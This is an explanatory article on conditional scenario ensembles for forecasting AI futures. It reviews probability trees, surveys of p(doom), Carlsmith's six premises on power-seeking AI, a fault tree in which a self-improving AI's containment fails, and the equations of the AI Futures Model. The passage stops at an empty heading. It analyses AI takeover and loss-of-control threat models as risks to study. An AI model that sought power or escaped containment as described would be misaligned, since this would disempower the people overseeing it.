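# Conditional scenario ensembles for AI futures: fixing some assumptions, sampling the rest, and reading the range of outcomes

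## What a conditional scenario ensemble is

A conditional scenario ensemble is a large set of simulated futures that share some assumptions and vary in the rest. An analyst fixes the assumptions of interest, draws the others at random from probability distributions, runs a model once for each set of values, and sorts each run into an end state such as good, bad or human extinction. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), the fixed assumption might be that AI systems are very hard to align, meaning that developers struggle to make them reliably pursue the intended goals. The speed of technical progress, the number of competing companies and the reactions of governments would vary between runs. The result is the share of runs that reach each end state under that assumption.

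"Conditional scenario ensemble" is not an established term. Analysts do much the same work under the names Monte Carlo analysis, exploratory modelling and what-if analysis, and climate researchers have a well-developed version of it.

### One story, one number, many worlds

People who discuss AI futures in public often either tell a detailed story or give a single probability that AI will end in catastrophe.

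*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a prominent story published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up its research while China tries to catch up and plans to steal its technology. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. The team wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped the draft and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also wrote a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

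This way of working has two advantages. A writer who must say what happens next runs into questions they could skip in a general argument, and readers can later check the concrete claims against events. One member of the team had written a less elaborate scenario in August 2021, which got many things wrong but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

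A reader cannot tell from a story how probable it is. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has a probability of only about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power), even though each step was likely. A single timeline also cannot show how probability is spread across dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across the board), while their median estimates were somewhat later. They therefore put more than half of the probability on years after 2027, the year in their title.

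A handful of stories is an improvement. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sketches five. In AI-Fizzle, progress soon stalls. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, much the same technology brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, but Futurama is mostly beneficial, while AI-Dystopia has mass surveillance and a tiny rich elite. In Singularia, superhuman AIs treat humanity kindly, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe it out. Aaronson and Barak set out the assumptions of each world and deliberately assign no probabilities. The worlds still have different implications for policy. Regulation matters little if AI fizzles, and ordinary regulation would at best delay extinction in Paperclipalypse. But the five are extreme cases, as Aaronson and Barak acknowledge, and the paper doesn't show what would happen in the many cases between them.

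The single number is called p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists several estimates: 10–25% from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, 10–30% from Elon Musk, more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and more than 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the risk at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasters have no agreed method for producing it and no past extinctions to count, and she cites evidence that experts forecast poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 169 experts and forecasters in late 2022, and in nearly every group the estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%.

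Part of this criticism also applies to ensembles, because somebody has to supply their probability distributions, and these remain judgements however much computing follows. But an ensemble can repair another defect of p(doom), which is stated without the reasoning behind it and sometimes without a firm date. (Shendruk herself restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030".) Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and both think there is no danger if alignment is easy. The first thinks there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, and that catastrophe follows in 80% of such cases. The second thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard, but that catastrophe follows in only 25% of such cases. They agree on the headline figure but on almost nothing that matters for policy, since the first should want to find out whether alignment is hard, while the second already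 has a fair idea of how people cope when it is.

An ensemble records the assumptions behind each outcome, which makes this kind of disagreement visible. It also covers many more possible futures than a few stories can. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the American research institute RAND, argue that any small number of stories about the future is "bound to be wrong". They propose working with hundreds to millions of scenarios, in the hope that at least one comes close enough to what happens. But each scenario in an ensemble has less detail than a story, and may be little more than a row of numbers and an ending. A reader who sees only the final percentages also cannot see the model that produced them.

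### The procedure in six steps

1. Name the parameters. A parameter is a named assumption that takes a value in every run, such as how hard alignment is or how many companies are in the race. Some parameters lie outside anyone's control, while others are choices open to a government or a company. Lempert and colleagues list the two kinds separately, as uncertainties and policy levers, because a decision-maker needs to know which is which.

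2. Choose a model. The model is the set of rules that turns a complete set of parameter values into a course of events. It can be a short tree of yes-or-no questions, a system of equations that steps through the years, or a game with human or machine players.

3. Give each free parameter a probability distribution. The distribution expresses parameter uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true value of an assumption. An analyst who has no idea whether alignment is easy or hard might spread the probability evenly, and one with strong views might concentrate it at one end.

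4. Pin the rest. To pin a parameter is to hold it at one value across the ensemble while the others vary. The analyst can do this by keeping only those sampled worlds in which the value happens to occur (filtering) or by forcing the value in every world (setting), and the two can give different answers.

5. Run the model many times. For each run the computer draws one value for every free parameter, adds any chance events, and follows the rules to the end. One such run is a world. All the worlds together, from one model or several, are the ensemble.

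6. Sort the worlds by end state. In a good world humanity survives without a lasting, severe loss. A bad outcome is a world in which humanity survives but does suffer such a loss, for example permanent dictatorship or loss of control to AI. Extinction needs no further definition.

If 10,000 worlds share a pinned assumption and 3,000 of them end badly, the analyst reports a 30% share of bad outcomes under that assumption. The analyst then changes the assumption and repeats the last steps to get a second share. Comparing the two is often more useful than either figure alone.

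The final step involves a value judgement. Aaronson and Barak observe that some people might call a future Futurama while others would call the same future AI-Dystopia. The analyst therefore has to write down the sorting rule, preferably before seeing the results.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right parts and connections, and running the same model more times does not reduce it. Sampling a million worlds from a model without governments gives no information about what governments might do. Long-range questions usually involve every kind of uncertainty at once. Lempert and colleagues call uncertainty "deep" when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In such cases they look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many worlds even if it is the best in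 few.

### Where the method comes from

The random sampling comes from Monte Carlo simulation, which Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and others developed at Los Alamos in the 1940s to model how neutrons move through matter. When a calculation has too many uncertain inputs to solve directly, researchers run it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and look at how the answers are distributed. Physicists could rely on the results because they had good reason to trust their equations, but nobody has equations that reliable for the future of AI.

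Steven Bankes, a researcher at RAND, worked out what a model is good for when such trust is missing. His starting point was military. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, tells a fictional story in which the US Joint Chiefs commission a combat simulation that is to include every relevant factor. It grows to several million lines of code, nobody can follow why it produces the results it does, and it finally collapses under its own weight, whereupon work begins on its successor. In his diagnosis neither size nor bad programming was the cause. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions are also very large, and they succeed. The difference is that experiments can verify their predictions, whereas no one can stage a third world war several times to check a combat model. (*AI 2027* contains the same comparison: its writers liken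 their task to predicting how a third world war would go.)

Bankes therefore separated predictive models, which experiment has validated, from exploratory models, which it cannot validate. He describes a run of an exploratory model as a computational experiment, not a forecast. The run yields information about the model itself and serves as one step in an argument, of the form "if we assume X, then Y follows computationally". The argument has to persuade by itself, just as a proof isn't believed because it is written on a blackboard. His article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), published in *Operations Research*, has become the usual reference for the distinction. A follow-up, *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), argues that because an analyst can run only some of the infinitely many possible models and cases, the central problem is how to choose the sample, and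 the research strategy needs validating rather than the model.

A conditional scenario ensemble combines these two traditions. Monte Carlo simulation requires a distribution for every uncertain input, but Bankes doubted that analysts would generally have them and expected human judgement to pick out the critical cases instead. Pinning is a workable compromise in which the analyst gives distributions to the parameters where they are defensible and tries out fixed values for the rest. In 2003, Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied the exploratory approach to long-range policy, with global sustainable development as their test case. They asked which actions today would serve long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

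Climate research offers the clearest example of pinning. Nobody can forecast population, energy policy and technology to 2100, so climate scientists take a pathway of emissions and land use, based on a socio-economic storyline, and run many different climate models under it. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, from the 2021 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives a "very likely" range of warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900, for each pathway: 1.0–1.8 °C with very low emissions, 2.1–3.5 °C with intermediate emissions and 3.3–5.7 °C with very high emissions. Each range reflects uncertainty about how the climate would respond to that pathway.

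The IPCC's scientists based these ranges on model runs and on observations of past warming, which they used to correct for models that, on average, reacted more strongly to greenhouse gases than other evidence supported. An ensemble of AI futures can't be corrected this way because no comparable record exists.

The choice of which variable to fix also affects the width of the range. In earlier rounds of the international scenario project, modellers fixed the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, now prefer to fix emissions and let each climate model calculate the concentration. They expect a wider spread of results, because the results will now include uncertainty about how oceans, soils and forests absorb carbon. Some fixed assumptions are easy to overlook. For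 all seven new pathways, the team assumed that climate change does no damage to economies or ecosystems, so that later studies of damage would not count it twice. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most in the high-emission cases.

### "How likely is this?" and "What follows if this is so?"

The IPCC's scientists answer only the second of these questions. Allan and colleagues say they do not assess the likelihood of individual scenarios. According to later IPCC slides (2023), no one can define that likelihood, but a full range of scenarios is still valuable for risk-averse planning. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to assign probabilities because that would require subjective judgements that are not widely shared in their field. They do require each pathway to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible.

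The highest pathway illustrates why the separation matters. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider it implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their judgment doesn't change the finding that very high emissions would bring 3.3–5.7 °C of warming. But a reader who took that range for a forecast would have been misled from the start, because it applies only if emissions are very high.

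In symbols, if A is the pinned assumption and E an end state, the ensemble estimates P(E | A), the probability of E given A, under the chosen model and distributions. An overall forecast also needs P(A), the probability of the assumption itself, and the chance of E when A is false:

P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)

A p(doom) figure corresponds to the left-hand side alone. A pinned ensemble can't supply P(A), because the analyst chose to put A into every world. Someone who pins "alignment is very hard" and finds extinction in most of the worlds has learnt something about the consequences of hard alignment within that model, but not whether alignment is hard. It would also be a mistake for a critic to reject the conditional result just because they think alignment will prove easy.

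Counting scenarios does not give P(A) either. National climate committees and the IPCC often rely on statistics from large collections of published emission scenarios, and *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) points out that such collections are unstructured and have come together by chance. If 70 out of 100 scenarios in a database assume a strong climate treaty, the 70% reflects what research teams chose to study. Likewise, most of a hundred published stories about AI might feature a race between the United States and China simply because their writers had that race in mind.

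## Probability trees that end in good, bad or extinct worlds

A probability tree is the simplest model that can generate an ensemble. The analyst writes down a series of questions about the future, gives each answer a probability, and labels every route through the questions as ending in a good, bad or extinct world. The total probability of each class depends on how the analyst defines it, and the definitions in existing surveys are very different.

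### Where surveys draw the lines

AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The project asks them to divide 100% among five possible effects of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that can outperform humans at every task): extremely good, good, neutral, bad and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the medians from the 2016 survey: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad.

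Extinction is only an example of "extremely bad" on this scale, so two respondents who imagine the same world, in which AI systems rule and people live on in comfort, can put it in different categories. The question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so a reader who wants a forecast would have to allow for the chance that nobody builds it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected to such assumptions, and argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the framing promotes the idea of an existential threat.

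AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists three wordings of the question, all of which combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One wording restricts the cause to a failure to control AI, and another sets a limit of 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the most general wording. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures.

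The Forecasting Research Institute keeps death and disempowerment apart. The 169 people it questioned in 2022 took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) tried to change each other's minds. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table takes the tournament's results from dig.watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

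The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave newer figures in May and June 2026. The results for the 10% threshold come from the Greek site insider.gr, which relayed a Bloomberg article about the panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results for smaller harms.

| Event caused by AI | Asked in | Deadline | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
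|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 2023 | none | 5% | not asked |
| Extinction | 2022 | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 2022 | 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 2026 | 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 2026 | 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2026 | 2050 | 62% | 70% |

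The last two rows have the same deadline and come from the same panel, but the experts' median rises from 2% to 62% because the threshold drops from hundreds of millions of deaths to 50 deaths. The word "catastrophe" doesn't specify a threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have "catastrophic" results within five years, with a million deaths or $100 billion of losses given as examples of a catastrophe.

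Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' median for 2100 hardly moved, while the experts' fell by more than half. The experts in 2026 were a different group from those in 2022, so the fall is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

The 2026 panel also gave forecasts under fixed assumptions about AI progress. The median expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters with differing views all said that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the increase in risk as roughly fivefold, which matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. With rapid progress, the median risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, so an analyst also has to decide whether a world that ends in a nuclear war not caused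 by AI belongs in the extinction class.

Every such probability also needs a deadline. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an undated extinction estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose reported estimate is 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These two estimates can't be ranked. Even the difference between "within the next decade" and "by 2030", which Shendruk treated as the same, is large. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030 and 54% by 2100.

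Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. In a September 2026 interview with The Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz contrasted the superforecasters' figures with a 2023 estimate by nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200. She concluded that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The comparison is unfair because the nine forecasters' estimate covered an extra century. But in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same question with the same deadline, and the experts' median was still 12%, compared with 2.1% for the superforecasters.

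### Survival without control

The hardest world to classify is one in which AI systems take power and humanity survives. It falls in the same category as extinction under the AI Impacts wording, but in the tournament it counts only if a great many people die.

The Forecasting Research Institute used another definition of "existential catastrophe" when it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The term covered extinction and any unrecoverable collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. One critic replied that a typical AI takeover would not meet this definition, because it would probably bring a booming economy and leave some humans alive. A tree with a separate class for bad outcomes can include such a takeover.

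Some worlds are still hard to classify as good, bad or extinct. *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list, includes one in which human-like AIs gradually replace the original humanity and most people feel good about it. This is extinction if only biological humans count, but its inhabitants would call it a success. In another, AI keeps everyone in "endless, passive bliss". A third has no advanced AI because a world government records every keystroke to stop anyone from building it. This world avoids an AI takeover but still belongs among the bad outcomes.

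How much AI changes the world is a separate question from whether the change is good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans did, the top level of the scale. A world at that level could be good, bad or extinct.

### How to calculate a tree

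Suppose an analyst thinks alignment is as likely to be hard as easy. If it is hard, there is a 40% chance that developers lose control of their systems, and if they do, a 50% chance that humanity dies out. If it is easy, there is a 10% chance that a small group uses obedient AI to seize permanent power. These figures are invented. The resulting tree has five routes.

| Route | Calculation | Probability | End state |
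|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, control lost, nobody survives | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% | extinction |
| Hard, control lost, people survive | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% | bad |
| Hard, control kept | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% | good |
| Easy, power seized | 0.5 × 0.1 | 5% | bad |
| Easy, no seizure | 0.5 × 0.9 | 45% | good |

Each probability is conditional, so it applies only to worlds that have reached that question. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each route, because every step has to happen, and then adds up the routes that share an end state, because no world can follow two of them. The result is 10% extinction, 15% bad and 75% good. With the AI Impacts wording, the combined figure for extinction and disempowerment would be 20%, or 25% if life under a permanent dictatorship also counts as disempowerment.

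To assume that alignment is hard, the analyst keeps only that branch of the tree. The probabilities are then 20% extinction, 20% bad and 60% good. If alignment is easy, they are 0%, 10% and 90%. Averaging the two sets with equal weights gives the original probabilities for the whole tree.

A computer could also sample the tree by making a random choice at every question. About 1,000 of 10,000 sampled worlds would end in extinction, give or take a few dozen. The exact calculation is quicker for five routes, but sampling becomes useful when a tree has too many routes to list or when the analyst replaces each single probability with a distribution.

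### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind in the study of AI risk follows a single route to catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument for catastrophe into six premises about events up to 2070.

The premises are about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith is concerned that systems with faulty objectives would seek power because power helps with almost any objective.

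| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
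| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people may survive. The 5% therefore covers both bad and extinct worlds, and Carlsmith does not split it between them.

The remaining 95% may include bad futures as well as good ones. Worlds drop out of the chain at every premise, including 35% at the first, because nobody can build the systems by 2070, and another 31% at the third, because alignment turns out to be manageable. Some of those worlds could still end in dictatorship or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith says he is examining one specific worry among many. Turning his chain into a full tree would require continuing each of the six exits to an end state.

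The chain is still useful for pinning. Suppose the first three premises are true, meaning the systems are feasible, the incentives are strong and alignment is hard. The remaining three probabilities multiply to about 25% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). On Carlsmith's numbers, pinning those three premises raises the risk to about five times the overall figure, but still leaves about a 75% chance that this particular catastrophe doesn't happen.

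In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Shorter timelines alone could not explain the increase, because even if the first two premises were certain, his original figures for the other four would give only 9.9%. He had almost certainly become more pessimistic about alignment, harmful power-seeking or humanity's ability to correct it.

### Fault trees, influence diagrams and sliders

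An analyst can also start from the disaster and work backwards. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) does this with a fault tree, which engineers use to assess the safety of nuclear power plants. The disaster is at the top, and each layer below it lists the events that could cause the layer above, with an AND gate where all of them must happen and an OR gate where any one is enough.

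In Barrett and Baum's model, the catastrophe begins with a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it greatly exceeds human intelligence. It happens only if six conditions all hold. Three give the AI a decisive advantage over humanity: superintelligence of this kind is possible, someone creates the seed AI, and containment fails. The other three make it dangerous: human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

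Barrett and Baum assumed in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they acknowledged that this is contestable. Their top event therefore excludes a world where people are powerless but unharmed, which Carlsmith would very probably count as catastrophic.

OR gates allow for several routes to the same event. If two independent projects each have a 30% chance of creating a seed AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). A single chain like Carlsmith's can't represent the routes separately, so one probability has to cover them all.

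Barrett and Baum left out the probabilities because they considered them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Their diagram still shows where an intervention would act, because it borrows from influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a decision to the events it affects. For example, review boards could stop risky projects, and confinement could limit what an AI can reach. Some interventions could either reduce or increase the risk. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but the enhanced humans might build something unsafe.

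Members of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) later rebuilt Carlsmith's argument as an interactive influence diagram of about 150 elements in the modelling software Analytica. Users set the six probabilities with sliders and see the running product. They can also load the estimates of reviewers whom Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, had asked to assess his report. The reviewers' median result was about 9%, but their results differed very widely. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

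The most original part of the MTAIR model is a second estimate, based on comparisons with broader classes of claims instead of the six premises. These classes include past predictions of human extinction, past predictions about transformative technologies, and the general record of futurism. The user chooses how much weight to give each estimate, and the model combines them. A weight of 3 on the premises makes them count three times as much as the comparisons. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights because they thought a detailed argument about an unprecedented event could easily be wrong in ways nobody had noticed.

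The *Map of AI Futures*, a personal web project, is closer to a full tree because it includes good endings. It is a flowchart with white boxes for questions, grey boxes for intermediate states, and green, yellow or red boxes for good, ambiguous or existentially bad outcomes. Moving a slider changes one conditional probability, and the chart immediately recalculates the chance of reaching each box.

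A reader can also click on any box to make it the starting point instead of the one marked "start here". The chart then shows what follows if the world has reached that state, which makes it a small pinned ensemble. However, each question has only one set of sliders, so if several routes lead to a box, the probabilities from there on are the same whether the world arrived after a decade of careful regulation or after a reckless race.

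One early user entered their own estimates into the map and got 8.9% extinction, 1.1% good and the rest ambiguous. Before using the map, they had estimated 10% extinction, 88% utopia and 2% ambiguous. The extinction figures nearly agree, but almost all the probability the user had given to utopia moved to ambiguous outcomes. Either the user's separate judgements were inconsistent with their general outlook or, as the user suspected, the map lacked the routes by which they expected things to go well. A disagreement this large is a reason to examine the questions and the colour coding before trusting either set of numbers.

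### Does a long chain understate the risk?

Multiplying many numbers below 1 gives a small result, and critics argue that this makes long chains misleadingly reassuring. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who should say 95% at each of six steps, but cautiously says 85%, ends up with 38% instead of 74%. Conditional probabilities are also hard to judge. The fifth premise is set in a world where AI systems have already caused over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, and a reader who judges it by today's world will probably estimate its probability too low.

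The argument's structure adds to the problem. Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong, while others, such as the AI researcher Nate Soares, list things that must go right, such as someone building an aligned system and then using it quickly enough to stop everyone else's dangerous ones. If survival required six successes at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe would be 74%.

Anyone whose probabilities are consistent will reach the same total whether the premises describe failures or successes, but the two layouts encourage different omissions. A list of necessary failures can hide alternative routes to disaster, while a list of necessary successes leaves little room for coping imperfectly, which is how humanity has handled earlier dangers. If the inputs are uncertain, the layout can also shift the median result, as the debate over an analysis called *"Dissolving" AI Risk* showed.

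A shorter chain of questions can help check a longer one. The MTAIR team suggested reducing Carlsmith's argument to three questions: when advanced AI arrives, how hard alignment is, and how likely a takeover is if the AI is misaligned. Carlsmith's figures imply about 25% for the last. A reader who would answer 50% if asked directly has found an inconsistency and can look for its source. The higher figure may still be wrong, because people asked a single question about takeover may think of one vivid story and forget the ways it could fail.

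### Missing branches and fixed order

Any future the analyst did not think of has zero probability in the tree. The invented example above includes a small group seizing power only where alignment is easy, but this could also happen where alignment is hard and developers keep control. Giving it the same 10% chance there would move three percentage points of probability from good outcomes to bad ones.

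Workshop participants found a larger gap of this kind in the MTAIR model. Like Carlsmith's report, the model is about AI systems that seek power, so it leaves out disasters in which rapid technological and social change gets out of hand even though no system is trying to take over. *60+ Possible Futures* can serve as a checklist for finding such gaps, since it also covers worlds in which people never build advanced AI and worlds in which they go extinct for unrelated reasons.

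Analysts usually handle missing outcomes by adding a branch for "something else" with its own probability. This keeps the listed outcomes from taking up all the probability, but nobody has a good way to set that branch's probability, and the analyst still has to guess how many of the unknown worlds are good. The MTAIR model's comparisons with past predictions serve a similar purpose. They can correct for general overconfidence, but they don't show which branch is missing.

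A tree also has a fixed order of questions, each answered once, whereas real events influence one another repeatedly. A minor AI disaster might lead to strict regulation, which would slow development and give researchers more time to work on alignment. Members of the 2026 forecasting panel disagreed about this, and some expected warning events to bring protective rules before any catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. Participants in the MTAIR workshop had the same difficulty when estimating Carlsmith's fourth premise. They had to average over worlds where aligned systems were already helping with defence, worlds where earlier accidents had provoked a strong response, and worlds where a misaligned system appeared too suddenly for any response.

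An analyst can add these possibilities as further questions, and the MTAIR participants proposed several such splits. But the tree then grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions produce up to 1,024 routes, and repeating them for a second year raises the maximum to more than a million. Somebody has to supply the conditional probabilities for each route. A branch for a takeover "by 2070" also combines one in 2030 with one in 2069, even though governments would have had almost four more decades to prepare for the second.

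## Simulations of AI progress over time

A simulation moves a modelled world forward in small time steps, each starting from the result of the last. It can therefore represent feedback, which a probability tree handles badly. If AI systems speed up research this year, next year's systems will be better and will speed it up further. A simulation can follow this for any number of years by applying the same few equations at each step.

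The most detailed simulations of AI futures calculate how quickly AI could take over the work of improving AI. Each run gives the dates on which AI reaches a series of milestones.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who wrote *AI 2027*, replaced the forecasting model behind that story in December 2025. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a trend in data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, meaning the length of task that the system completes at a given rate of success. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. The simplest forecast extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to replace human programmers.

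The AI Futures Project corrects that forecast in three ways. Compute (the processing power of AI chips) and research staff cannot grow at today's rates forever, which would slow the trend. AI already does some of the research, which would speed it up. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the one before.

Making each doubling easier than the last can have a very large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 60 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.9)), so the horizon becomes infinite after five years. If every doubling takes six months, the horizon doubles ten times in five years and grows about a thousandfold. The AI Futures Project prefers the accelerating curve because it expects AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length, and steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon.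 In the actual model, the doublings depend on the growth of software and compute, not directly on time.

The whole approach relies on the horizon as a measure of ability, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that the horizon greatly overstates performance on real research work.

### One step of the simulation

The model simulates a company trying to build artificial general intelligence. The company's progress depends on compute, coding labour from people and AI, and research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). It divides its compute in fixed proportions between training new systems, running experiments and running AI coders. Each step has five parts.

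1. Effective compute: E = C × S. C is the compute for training and S is software efficiency. If a better algorithm lets the company train an equally good system with half the chips, S has doubled. E is the model's main measure of AI ability.

2. Coding labour, L. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as E grows. Tasks that still need people hold up the rest, because finishing one task is a poor substitute for finishing another. Adding coders also has diminishing returns. L grows roughly with the square root of their number, so four times as many coders get through about twice as much.

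3. Experiments: X = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r). X is the rate at which the company completes experiments, K is its compute for experiments (after an allowance for diminishing returns) and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The central estimate of r is about −0.15. Because r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and X levels off at a value that depends only on K. However many AI coders the company has, it eventually runs short of compute to test their ideas.

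4. Research effort: R = T × X. T is the average research taste of the people and AI systems choosing the experiments. AI replaces whichever researchers it has overtaken, so T rises slowly at first and then quickly.

5. Software progress: dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β). The left side is the speed at which software efficiency improves. Dividing both sides by S gives a percentage growth rate of R ÷ S^β, so β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find. With β at 0.315, the value in Lifland's median case, software that is ten times as efficient needs about twice the research effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

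The new value of S then goes back into the first equation.

### Three stages and five milestones

The same equations apply throughout a run, but different parts matter at different times. In the first stage, AI gradually takes over coding. In the second, coding is plentiful and the company needs better research taste. The third stage, the intelligence explosion, begins when AI no longer needs human researchers and ends near the physical limits of intelligence.

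The AI Futures Project gives each milestone a definition precise enough for a computer to date it.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company that dismissed all its human coders would work as fast as one with only human coders, using 5% of its compute for the AI coders |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Research taste is as good as if every human researcher at the company were as skilled as the best one, and coding is fully automatic |
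| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | It could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States and is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

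The last two milestones concern general ability, but the equations describe AI research. The AI Futures Project describes the conversion between them as very rough.

Whether the third stage is explosive depends on β and on m, the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. If compute and coding stop improving and only taste gets better, taste is proportional to S^m and the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress then speeds up as software improves if m is larger than β, and slows if m is smaller, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

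Taste doubles once for every 1/m doublings of S. Over that interval the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m), so the next doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long. In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and improvements in taste alone do not produce an explosion. But in 38% of the simulations each doubling takes less time than the last, an outcome that the median case leaves out. Runs without this acceleration can still reach superintelligence because compute also grows in the full model.

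### Whose parameters?

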